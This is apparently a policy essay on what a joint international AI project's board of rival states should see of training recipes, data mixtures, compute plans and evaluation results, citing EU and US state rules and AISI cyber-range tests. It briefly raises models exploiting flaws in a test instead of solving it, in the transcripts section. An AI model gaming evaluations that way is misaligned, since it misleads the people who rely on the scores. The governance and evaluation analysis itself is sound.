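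In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a training recipe, retrain the model and measure how much more computation it needs. Gundlach and colleagues did this with transformers, varying the activation functions, normalisation, position encodings, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Most changes reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from moving from LSTMs to transformers, gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9 because some improvements fix the same problem. Multiplying the published gains of a leaked recipe's parts would therefore overestimate its value.

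In Patel and Han's experiments, which used the compute budget of a very small model, six years of progress in public recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. OLMo 2's developer, the American institute Ai2, published the model's data, code and training settings along with its weights, so any rival can start from that recipe. A joint project's recipe therefore helps a rival only where it improves on OLMo 2's and other public recipes.

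These factors understate how much a recipe helps on a large run. As models, data centres and training times grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, which can waste months of computing. Patel and Han think better recipes helped mainly by making larger amounts of computation usable at all, which their small runs couldn't show.

The settings in a training recipe can also be valuable to a rival. Gundlach's team found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using SGD, an older method of adjusting weights, with batches of more than 128 examples. Another group reported in 2025 that with the right settings SGD comes very close to Adam, the usual choice. The right settings for a method can take researchers years to find, but they fit on a single page. A partner's engineer is therefore more likely to leave with them memorized than with the full code for a training run, which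 is much longer.

### Data mixtures

In the same experiments, better public data collections cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025, more than three times the saving from recipes. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web. Its creators chose which pages to keep using a classifier, a small model that predicts which pages will improve the model being trained.

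Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from data. Ho finds this largely persuasive. He points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar algorithms, whereas tenfold algorithmic progress each year would have made DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2.

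Estimates of the savings from better data vary widely between studies. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the creators of DCLM, an open data collection from 2024, claimed a tenfold saving, but in the same comparison most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other. Epoch describes Olmo 3, a later OLMo model, as outperforming the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens. Its training included distillation, so better data can explain at most part of that result.

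Patel and Han also found that data and recipes contributed almost independently to test scores, with a simple sum of the two effects explaining 88% of the variation. A rival could therefore gain from a stolen data mixture while keeping its own recipe, and protecting only one would leave much of the benefit exposed. But the gains don't multiply. Multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 gives about 44, whereas the yearly rate of 1.57 for the newest recipe and data together comes to about 15 over the six years.

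Data may matter less at the frontier. Patel and Han warn that a small model has little capacity, so every bad page harms it, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering can even hurt, because the developer then has to repeat the same pages many times. Their tests were also mostly easy multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored worse than OpenWebText on these tests but might well do better on programming or law.

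A partner that obtains the data mixture's filtering rules, classifier and proportions can rebuild much of the collection, because most of the public collections in the experiment came from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. The rules, classifier and proportions are also compact compared with the data. They are not enough to rebuild material that the project bought or commissioned. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, including expert work and simulated tasks for training. A rival that learns only that 5% of the mixture consists of such tasks would know what kind of data it needs, but would still have to make or buy it.

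Some project staff will need to know how the recipe and the data affect each other without seeing both. The RAND researchers give the example of a researcher at an imaginary company who chooses data and wants to know how the efficiency of a secret recipe depends on the kinds of data used. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. With formal compartments, someone cleared for the recipe summarizes the relationship and sends the summary through a logged channel. The researcher can do her job, and a thief who breaks into her computer gets the summary rather than the recipe.

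A governor could receive similar summaries. Writing them takes some care, because a sentence such as "efficiency drops sharply when computer code falls below a fifth of the data" reveals part of the data mixture even though it omits the recipe.

### Compute plans

A compute plan contains four kinds of information, and they differ greatly in what they would give a rival:

| Part of the plan | What outsiders can already estimate | What a rival would learn |
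|---|---|---|
| Total chips, operations and cost | The size of major data centres and, roughly, of many training runs | Very little about how to build a model |
| Schedule | When large data centres will open | When to expect the next model, and sometimes how well the project uses its chips |
| Division among training stages | The split between experiments and final runs at a few companies | Which stages the project thinks are worth paying for |
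| Cluster engineering | Published techniques | How to keep a very large number of chips working together |

A project's total compute is hard to keep secret. Epoch estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. It also estimates the computation behind individual models, at 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and, more speculatively, 4 × 10^25 for o1. A governor who sees the project's total therefore learns little that a careful outsider couldn't estimate.

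The schedule would help a rival time its own releases or diplomacy, but the rival would learn little about methods from it without other figures. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, 100,000 of them would perform 8.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. If the project reports 4.3 × 10^26 for such a run, a partner can calculate that the chips averaged half their theoretical speed, and so learn how good the project's engineering is, though not how to match it.

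How a compute budget is divided among training stages reveals part of the recipe. Ho found too little public information about post-training to estimate how fast its computation was growing, so a partner that saw the split would know something that specialists have been unable to work out. A rival that saw a budget in early 2024 moving a large share of computation into post-training could have begun work on reasoning models before OpenAI released the first one that September. It wouldn't have known the technique, but it would have known which stage to investigate. Published results can help followers in the same way. Shares for individual experiments reveal even more, because dropping an experiment from the next budget suggests that it failed.

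Cluster engineering is know-how for spreading a model over thousands of chips, moving data between them without delays, and recovering when some of them break. A quarter of the methods on Barnett's list needed almost no total computation to develop, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, but their inventors needed a lot of hardware to test them. ZeRO, a method for dividing up the memory that training requires, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A state with plenty of weaker chips might value this knowledge more than a better architecture, because its difficulty is making those chips work as one machine.

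### Limits on raw and on effective compute

The kind of training limit in the project's treaty affects how much of this knowledge must be shared. Forethought proposes limiting members' own training to 10^27 operations of raw compute, which an inspector can check with arithmetic. At full speed, 100,000 H100s need 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to perform that many operations, whatever software they run. A site the size of Colossus 2 could do it in about eight days, so the inspector would also have to monitor how long the chips spend on one job. The inspector can do all this without knowing the model's architecture or data.

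A limit on effective compute would match the danger better than a limit on raw compute, because better methods make a model more capable just as more chips do. But an inspector would have to measure how efficient the methods are by retraining a model with and without them, preferably at several scales, since the gain may change with scale. The inspector would need the recipe, the data mixture and a lot of compute.

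The answer would also depend on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two compared with an ordinary transformer. Two honest inspectors could therefore disagree about whether a member had broken the treaty unless its text specified the reference model, the scale and the test. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan to report rises in effective compute to the board has the same problem.

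A raw limit has the opposite fault of loosening as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^27 operations two years from now would match one of 9 × 10^27 today. The board could compensate by cutting the limit to a third each year, using public estimates of progress and without reading anyone's recipe. But if methods actually improved tenfold a year, the effective compute allowed under the limit would still grow about elevenfold in two years.

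## What does a board need to know in order to decide?

A board could lower a limit on raw compute every year without reading anyone's training recipe. Its other decisions require varying amounts of knowledge. Under the decision test, governors need only the facts that could change their vote on each decision, and the rest can stay with the staff.

### Seven decisions and the facts behind them

Forethought's draft treaty has a list of major decisions, and some of them need hardly anything from the project's files. To choose the company that will build the system, governors need bids and track records. To rule on whether a non-member is "in good standing", and so entitled to a share of the profits, they need evidence about that country's data centres and cyberattacks. Other decisions depend on what the staff know about the project's own models and finances:

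| Decision | Least information that could change the vote | Would a summary do? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a training run | Cost, total computation and dates; the chance that the model will cross a risk limit; whether safeguards will be ready by then | Yes |
| Set risk limits | What harm a model could do at each level of ability, how sure the staff are, and how much delay each limit would cause | No, governors need the reasoning |
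| Release a model | Whether the model stayed within each limit, by what margin, how hard the testers tried and what they left untested | Usually, unless a result is close to a limit |
| Pause | How fast the models are approaching the next limit, when safeguards will be ready, and how large a lead the project has | Yes, if staff have to send it without being asked |
| Respond to an incident | What happened, who was harmed, whether it is still going on, and what the staff propose | Yes at first; the cause can come later |
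| Share benefits | Income, costs, and how much computing is available for members' use | Yes |
| Judge whether the managers keep their word | What they promised, what they did, and an account from somebody else | Not if the managers write it |

Governors vote on a training run before the model exists, so they have to rely on forecasts. Suppose the staff estimate a 30% chance that the model will cross the next limit on hacking ability, and expect the matching safeguards to be ready two months after training ends. Either estimate might change a vote, and neither contains anything about how to train a model. But if a governor asks why the forecast is so much higher than last year's, an honest answer might reveal that the project has a new method, as a reported jump in effective compute would. It would be safer to show how earlier forecasts compared with what the models turned out to do, which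 would help governors judge how much to trust the new one.

Setting the limits takes the most understanding. A board can't sensibly choose between a 10% and a 30% limit on a hacking test without knowing what an attacker could do with a model at each level. Little of that knowledge is about how to build models, although some of it may be about how to misuse them.

The size of the project's lead matters to a vote on a pause, because a project that is a year ahead can pause with less risk of being overtaken than one that is a month ahead. A rival's governor would also like to know the lead, since it shows how hard the rival has to work to catch up, and the rival may even vote for a pause to gain time. Knowing the lead gives the rival no technical help, so the figure doesn't count as uplift, but a project might still prefer to give it as "more than six months" or "less than six months".

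### Who gets what under existing law

No law yet governs what a board made up of rival states may read. But rules for AI developers already set out who gets which information, and some of these distinctions would suit a joint project.

#### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, as CSET, Toner's centre at Georgetown, notes, and helps developers comply with the AI Act. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Act's rules for these models become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), developers keep a file on each model. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which they may use for the file, has a row of crosses beside each item. The crosses mark whether it is meant for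 the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), for national authorities, or for downstream firms, which build products on the model. Often all three get the same fact at different precision, or only some of them get it:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | Two significant figures | A range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion | The same range |
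| Computation used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | – |
| Size of the data sets | Two significant figures | One significant figure | – |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days | A range, such as one to three months | – |
| Training stages and the reasons for design choices | General description | General description | – |
| Cleaning and processing of the data | General description | General description | General description |
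| Hardware and software needed to use the model | – | – | Description |

Downstream firms receive their items without asking. The AI Office has to request its own items and those for national authorities, and each request must state a legal basis and a purpose and ask only for what is strictly necessary. As the last row of the table shows, what a recipient gets depends on its task rather than its rank. The AI Office is the most powerful of the three, but it has no use for installation instructions.

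A joint project could round its figures in the same way. The AI Office could use the operations and chip-days on the form to work out how efficiently a developer runs its chips, and a partner could do the same with a detailed compute plan. A national authority could not work this out, because it would see only an order of magnitude for the operations and a range of months, with no chip count.

The form also shows that rounding a figure may not hide it. Developers tell both the AI Office and the national authorities how much computation the finished model uses on a stated task, to two significant figures. The form's sample entries are 5.1 × 10^17 operations and a task of generating 100,000 tokens, which together give 5.1 × 10^12 operations per token. A transformer needs roughly two operations per token for each active weight, so a national authority could estimate that the model has about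 2.5 trillion active weights, although the form's range would give it only "more than 1 trillion". The sample entries are separate illustrations and don't describe a real model, and the estimate would be wrong if the developer had measured chip time instead of counting operations. Still, a project that rounds one figure for its governors has to check whether they could work it out from the others. Secrecy specialists use the term compilation for separately harmless items that reveal a secret when combined.

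Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have further duties. Before selling a model, they give the AI Office a report on its risks. The report contains the test results, the elicitation methods and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes in general terms the techniques the developer plans to use over the next six months.

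A developer acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version at once. The interim version is the closest thing in the Code to an official minimum. It gives the reasons for judging the risks acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would stop holding, and how the developer made the decision. It also covers anything about the model that materially changes the risks. The Code's examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models and the characteristics of more efficient architectures.

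A joint board could copy the part about reasons almost word for word. The second part would give a rival some of the project's most valuable algorithmic insights. The Code's drafters could ask for the second part because the AI Office doesn't compete with the companies it regulates.

The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except for material that the developer's country requires it to withhold under national security laws. In a joint project, an exception like this would let the state that hosts the staff and data centres decide what the other owners may read. Partners would probably want the treaty to override the host's secrecy law, or at least to list what the host may withhold.

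#### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California enacted its law in September 2025. New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. That law takes effect on the same date and its audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

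The text of the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) divides information among three audiences:

- The public gets the developer's safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of the assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
- The state's Office of Emergency Services gets confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that the company uses internally. It also gets a report of any critical safety incident within 15 days. The report form asks for the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use.
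- The company's own officers and directors receive, at least once a quarter, the concerns about catastrophic risk that safety staff have raised anonymously. A director whom a disclosure accuses of wrongdoing doesn't receive it.

The last of these rules is the most relevant to a joint project because it gives directors information that no manager has rewritten. The project's governors could have the same right. But an engineer's complaint about an unsafe training method may well describe the method, so somebody outside management would have to remove those details before passing the complaint on.

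California's rule on redactions is also worth copying. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A governor who reads "we removed two pages on elicitation because they would help a rival train a stronger model" can ask whether those pages affect the conclusion, which they would not think to ask if the summary didn't mention the removal.

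New York has nearly the same arrangement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and public reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident, and lets the state office pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies at its own discretion. That discretion would worry partners in a joint project, who would want to know in advance which of a board member's colleagues at home could read the board's papers.

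The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires a yearly independent audit. The auditor sees everything the audit reasonably needs, including the unredacted originals, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The public and the state then get a redacted version of the auditor's report.

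The regulator therefore holds the full record in Europe, an auditor reads it in Illinois, and the developer keeps it in California and New York. A project with a rival on its board would probably prefer the Illinois arrangement, because the board could read an auditor's conclusions without receiving the evidence. However, that arrangement will be untested until 2028.

### Thurnherr's three tiers

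These laws deal with companies that report to their own authorities. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) covers sharing between states, specifically what the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs) should pass on to the others in their international network. AISIs are government bodies that study and test advanced AI, and the British and American ones have better access to frontier companies than the rest.

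Under her framework, the institutes start with information that would be useful to share, then ask whether it could include a company's proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, they should share it by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network, though they might still give it to a close ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

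| Tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| "No brainers" (share by default) | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; software for running tests; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area" (decide case by case) | Early safety and evaluation research; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; results of tests after release; results of tests before release, if the institutes share them after release |
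| "High trust" (don't share with the network) | Reports of cyberattacks on AI companies; results of tests before release, if the institutes share them before release; access to unreleased models; weights, proprietary data sets, algorithmic secrets and detailed knowledge of how a company develops its models |

Results from testing a model before its release appear in two tiers, depending only on when the institutes share them. Thurnherr gives two reasons for stricter sharing rules before release. The company could lose out if commercial competitors learned the results early, and might then stop trusting the institute. A geopolitical rival could also use the results to erode the lead of the company's home country. Both dangers shrink once the model is on sale, because anyone can then buy access and test it.

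Leaked test results for an unreleased model would also show a thief that there is something worth stealing and where it is. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a rival who wants to use theft to reach the frontier, rather than follow it, has to steal a model while it is still internal.

A joint project's board votes on a release when the results are most sensitive, and it can't wait for them, because a bad result that arrives after the release is too late to change the vote. The institutes Thurnherr discusses can wait, since they share information to build trust, agree on standards and avoid duplicating work, and nobody in the network has to approve the model. Her two questions are close to the uplift test, with commercial secrecy added, but nothing in her framework corresponds to the decision test.

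The project could instead send the results in two parts. Before the vote, governors would learn whether the model had stayed within each limit, by what margin, and how thoroughly the staff had tested it. After the release, they would get the scores for each task, with any detail that still looked dangerous removed. But if the project used a model only for its own research and never released it, governors would never get the second part. Delaney and Acharya expect companies to keep more of their best models internal as the models become useful for AI research. A joint project would have the same incentive, so its board would also need a vote on internal use and regular reports about it. California's quarterly summaries could be a template for those reports.

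### Can a board govern on summaries?

A board that sees only summaries may approve whatever the managers propose. The managers decide what goes into the summary and usually attach a recommendation. They also know the answer to any question a governor is likely to ask, so a governor who has nothing else to read can only agree or be obstructive.

Suppose a board reads in a summary that the model failed all the hardest hacking tasks. The testers ran each task ten times, but the summary omits this. If the model's real chance of success on one of these tasks is 1% per attempt, it has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of failing ten times in a row. An attacker who made a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, since the chance of failing every time is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. The summary is true but misleads the board about the risk. The number of attempts would have given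 the board grounds to object, and it is of no use to anyone who wants to build a model.

The laws don't fully close this gap. California and New York forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The managers in this example may sincerely believe their model is safe. The law firm Akerman notes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own safety framework.

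Giving the board only thin summaries would also shift power towards the state that hosts the contractor and half the data centres, which in Forethought's design would be the United States. The host can learn a good deal by other means, since its own agencies may test the models and its officials know the engineers. Smaller partners would depend on the summaries, so secrecy meant to stop a rival from learning how to build the models could leave friendly members unable to check the host.

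Most votes depend on thresholds and trends, which a governor can follow without seeing the underlying work. Suppose the board has agreed not to release a model that succeeds in more than 20% of attempts on a set of hacking tasks, and three successive models score 4%, 7% and 12%. The governors can see from these four numbers that the newest model is within the limit. They can also see that each score is about 1.7 times the one before, so the next model will probably score around 20%, and the board should ask now whether the safeguards will be ready.

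The board also needs to know the margin for error. If the staff think better elicitation could add 5 points to the newest model's score, the worst case is 17% and the release can go ahead. If it could add 10 points, the worst case is 22% and the board should refuse. Developers who sign the EU Code must similarly leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, among other things. The Code also requires measurable risk tiers for the main risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. A summary with the score, the limit, the margin and the number of attempts would be enough for most release votes.

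When a result falls within the margin, or when the model does something dangerous that no limit covers, the governors need some of the evidence itself. The random samples in the EU Code are a reasonable starting point. Developers supply at least five from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Because the samples are random, managers can't pick the flattering ones. Whether such samples are safe to show a rival depends on what is in them.

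Governors also have more power to get answers from managers in some votes than in others. A release needs the board's approval, so under Forethought's voting rule, four of the nine founders could withhold their consent until the managers explained a doubtful result. But training continues unless the board acts to pause it. Governors who lack the facts to argue for a pause lose, and managers who would rather continue have no reason to volunteer those facts. The reporting rules for a pause therefore have to be stricter than those for a release. Staff should have to report automatically whenever a model comes within a fixed distance of a limit, and include the margin and the trend.

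## When do evaluation results help a rival build a better model?

Governors need a score, a limit, a margin for error and the number of attempts to vote on a release. The testers' files contain much more, including the tasks, the prompts and tools that produced the model's best results, and every command it typed. This material would help a governor judge the result, and some of it would help a rival's engineers train a model.

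In April 2026, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, taking over the network requires 32 steps, from scouting it to controlling all of it, and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. No model had taken over the network before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

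If a joint project ran the same test on its own model, its staff could report the result at any of five levels of detail:

| Level of detail | What the report would contain | What a board learns | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "Over the limit" | Whether its own rule forbids the release | News that such a model exists |
| Score with uncertainty | 3 of 10 attempts, 22 of 32 steps on average, and a range for the true rate | How close the model is to the limit, and how sure the staff can be | An idea of how far its own models trail |
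| Test conditions and elicitation effort | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt, nobody defending the network, the prompts and tools | Whether the true ability could be higher, or the real danger lower | Little from the budget, possibly a lot from the prompts and tools |
| Tasks and graders | The simulated network and the software that checks each step | Whether the test resembles a real attack | A ready-made training exercise |
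| Full transcripts | Every command, every reply and the model's reasoning | How the model did it, and whether it exploited a flaw in the test | Worked solutions to train on, and usable attack methods |

### The verdict and the score

AISI set no limit for The Last Ones, but suppose a board had agreed to hold back any model that can take over the network more than half the time. Mythos Preview succeeded 3 times in 10, so it would have passed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded 6 times in 10 a month later, so that version would have failed. A governor told in April only that the model had passed would have had no warning of this.

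Ten attempts are too few to support either verdict, though. By Wilson's standard formula for 95% confidence intervals, 3 successes in 10 fit any true success rate from about 11% to 60%, and 6 in 10 fit any rate from 31% to 83%. Both ranges include 50%. A hundred attempts would narrow the range to about 10 points either way. On a harder network that AISI built later, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a hundred runs would cost only about $17,000.

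A score, like the size of the project's lead, gives a rival no technical help, and governments already publish scores for each other's models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint publication of the British and American institutes, gives hacking scores with 95% confidence intervals for a model from China's Moonshot AI and compares it with other models.

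### How hard the testers tried

In April, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so its score was a lower bound on its ability. Testers often stop much earlier. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual, summarised a model's earlier work when it grew too long, and let models submit answers repeatedly.

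The effect varied a lot between tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, repeated submissions added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 points when the software told them whether each answer was right. The newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones before it used up its tokens, so a bigger budget alone would probably not have raised its score much.

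A governor who doesn't know the test conditions can't tell a model that has reached the limit of its ability from one that ran out of budget. Some conditions also make a result look more alarming than it is. On The Last Ones, AISI gave the model access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

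AISI built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI team was responding to the attack, and a router setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These facts could change a vote but would not help anyone train a model.

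Elicitation techniques are more sensitive. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This helps evaluators, but it also improved performance on many tasks, and developers have since written it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A rival that learned of such a technique could use it on its own models the same day.

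AISI could publish most of its method because it uses a simple setup. This lets it compare models over time, though it acknowledges that the setup understates what they can do. A joint project's board should want staff to elicit the strongest performance they can from a model, because attackers will try to do the same. As staff get better at this, they can show a rival less of their method. They can still report the token budget, the number of attempts, the hours of staff time, and how much the score rose between the simple setup and the best one.

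### Tests as training material

According to *AutoGym* (2026), reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, requires a task, an environment to attempt it in, and a verifier that can tell success from failure. An automatically graded test has all three. The Last Ones, for example, has an objective, a simulated network and a way to check each completed step, so a developer with the files could have a model attack the network thousands of times and learn from the results.

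Credit for each step is especially useful to a developer whose model is weak. Suppose the model gets each of the 32 steps right 80% of the time and one failure ends the attempt. It will finish the whole attack in 0.8^32, or about 0.08%, of attempts. If the grader rewards only finished attacks, training gets almost no reward signal, whereas rewarding each step lets the model learn from nearly every attempt.

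*RLVE* (2025) measured what such material can add by training a reasoning model on 400 automatically graded environments that generate new problems and adjust the difficulty to the model's level. The model's scores on six reasoning tests rose by an average of 3.37 points. Continuing its original training raised them by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computation. The gain is small in absolute terms, and the model had only 1.5 billion weights, so it's hard to predict what a frontier developer would get from the same approach.

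Training on one network helps a model much less than training on 400 environments, because a model that practises repeatedly on one network mostly learns that network. AISI's 71 smaller hacking challenges would be better training material than The Last Ones. But realistic tests take a long time to build, and a rival that obtained them would save that time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute first adapted public hacking challenges, then built its own networks because the public challenges were too simple and unrealistic. The institute took five months to build one of these networks, Zero Energy.

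Another reason for the board to leave the tasks with the testers is that a leak would ruin the test for partners who only want to know whether the AI is safe, because a model that has practised on a test will score well whether or not it has the general skill. Governors can judge how realistic a test is from a description like the one AISI published, which covers the size of the network, the number of steps, which defences were missing and how long a human would need.

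### Tests that contain state secrets

Testing an AI on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons can leak secrets that have nothing to do with AI. The people who write the questions have to know the answers, and some of the answers may be classified. The questions alone might reveal which steps weapons scientists find difficult. Bucknall and colleagues raise the same concern about estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, because a good estimate may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

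Grading software can also reveal a test's answers. Suppose a partner state may run its own model on a multiple-choice test on weapons, with 100 questions and four options each, and the software shows whether each answer is right. The partner can submit A for every question, then B, then C. After three submissions it knows the whole answer key, because D must be right wherever A, B and C were wrong.

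It would be safer for the state that owns the secrets to run the test itself and send the board one overall result. The other partners would then have to trust that state's report, which they may not want to do if the state is also a rival. Secure testing environments that keep the test data private might eventually ease this problem, and Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with them.

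### Transcripts

Staff can settle some doubts only by reading the transcripts. For example, the score looks the same whether a model broke into the network as a real attacker would or exploited a fault in the simulation, like the router mistake in Zero Energy.

Transcripts are also the part of the file that would help a rival most. With them, a rival could skip much of the work of distillation, because the testers have already chosen hard problems and the grader has already marked the successful attempts. Ten attempts at The Last Ones could use up to a billion tokens, a quarter of the 4 billion that can be enough to distill DeepSeek's R1. Most of those tokens are probably the model rereading its earlier work, so there is much less new text, but almost all of it is difficult work.

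Transcripts of successful attacks would also help human hackers. On Zero Energy, the models came up with new techniques and built their own tools, which someone with the transcripts could copy without any AI.

For this reason, a test like this one is a poor fit for the rule in the EU's Code of Practice that calls for at least five random samples from each relevant test. If a sample is a whole attempt, five would be half of everything the model did on The Last Ones. Staff could instead give governors short random extracts, after removing working attack code. For a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, each sample may be only a few lines long, and governors could safely read hundreds of refusals.

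### Is knowing that it can be done half the secret?

Even when an evaluation result gives only a verdict, a rival learns from it that someone has built a model with a certain ability. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote, with the atomic bomb in mind, that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to it.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a method would be worth 10 to a rival if it worked, and costs 3 to try. If the rival thinks it has a 20% chance of working, the expected gain is 2, which is less than the cost, so the rival won't try it. If a leaked test result raises the chance to 60%, the expected gain is 6 and the rival will. Thurnherr describes the same effect when she warns that leaked results could guide competitors towards research they wouldn't have considered promising. The effect is larger when the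 result is a surprise. News that a model had solved Zero Energy, which AISI had expected to remain unsolved all year, would have changed a rival's estimates more than news of a model that did slightly better than the last one.

But a rival can't tell from a test result which method worked. If ten methods are equally plausible and only one is right, the rival will need five or six tries on average to find it. If each try costs 3, the search will cost more than 16 on average, for something worth 10.

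#### From o1-preview to R1

The race to build reasoning models is a good test of Wiener's claim. When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it published test scores and described its general approach, but hid the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, and that results improved with more training and more thinking time. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days after o1-preview, and R1 after 130 days, on 20 January 2025.

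DeepSeek's paper on R1 described a surprisingly simple method, in which the team gave its base model, V3, problems with answers that software could check and rewarded it for correct answers and for using the required format. This experimental version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71% on the AIME mathematics competition during training. The finished R1 went through several more training stages, starting with a small set of worked examples, and scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. The team also listed two approaches that hadn't worked for them: using a trained model to judge intermediate steps, and a search method known from game-playing programs.

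DeepSeek's researchers credited OpenAI with being the first to improve results by making a model reason for longer, so they knew about o1. The timing doesn't prove that o1 guided their work, though it also looks suggestive. DeepSeek may already have been on its way to R1, since it had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. If it did take a hint from OpenAI, that may have come before September, since Reuters had reported in July on a secret OpenAI project to improve reasoning.

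The other developers that followed OpenAI within months might all have reacted to the announcement, or public research might have brought the same step within everyone's reach. DeepSeek may also have learned from the outputs of American models, as US agencies allege, though o1's outputs would have been less useful because its reasoning was hidden. DeepSeek's records of how it divided its chips before and after 12 September would help to show how much the announcement mattered, but the company hasn't published them. Without knowing how long DeepSeek would have taken on its own, nobody can say whether the announcement helped it half as much as the secret itself would have, or a tenth as much.

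The case is also weaker evidence about test scores than it seems, because OpenAI announced the kind of method along with the results. Knowing the kind of method cuts the rival's list of ten candidates to one or two, which makes them worth trying. A joint project therefore takes much less risk by telling its board that a model's score has jumped than by explaining why.

### Testing and research that rivals could do together

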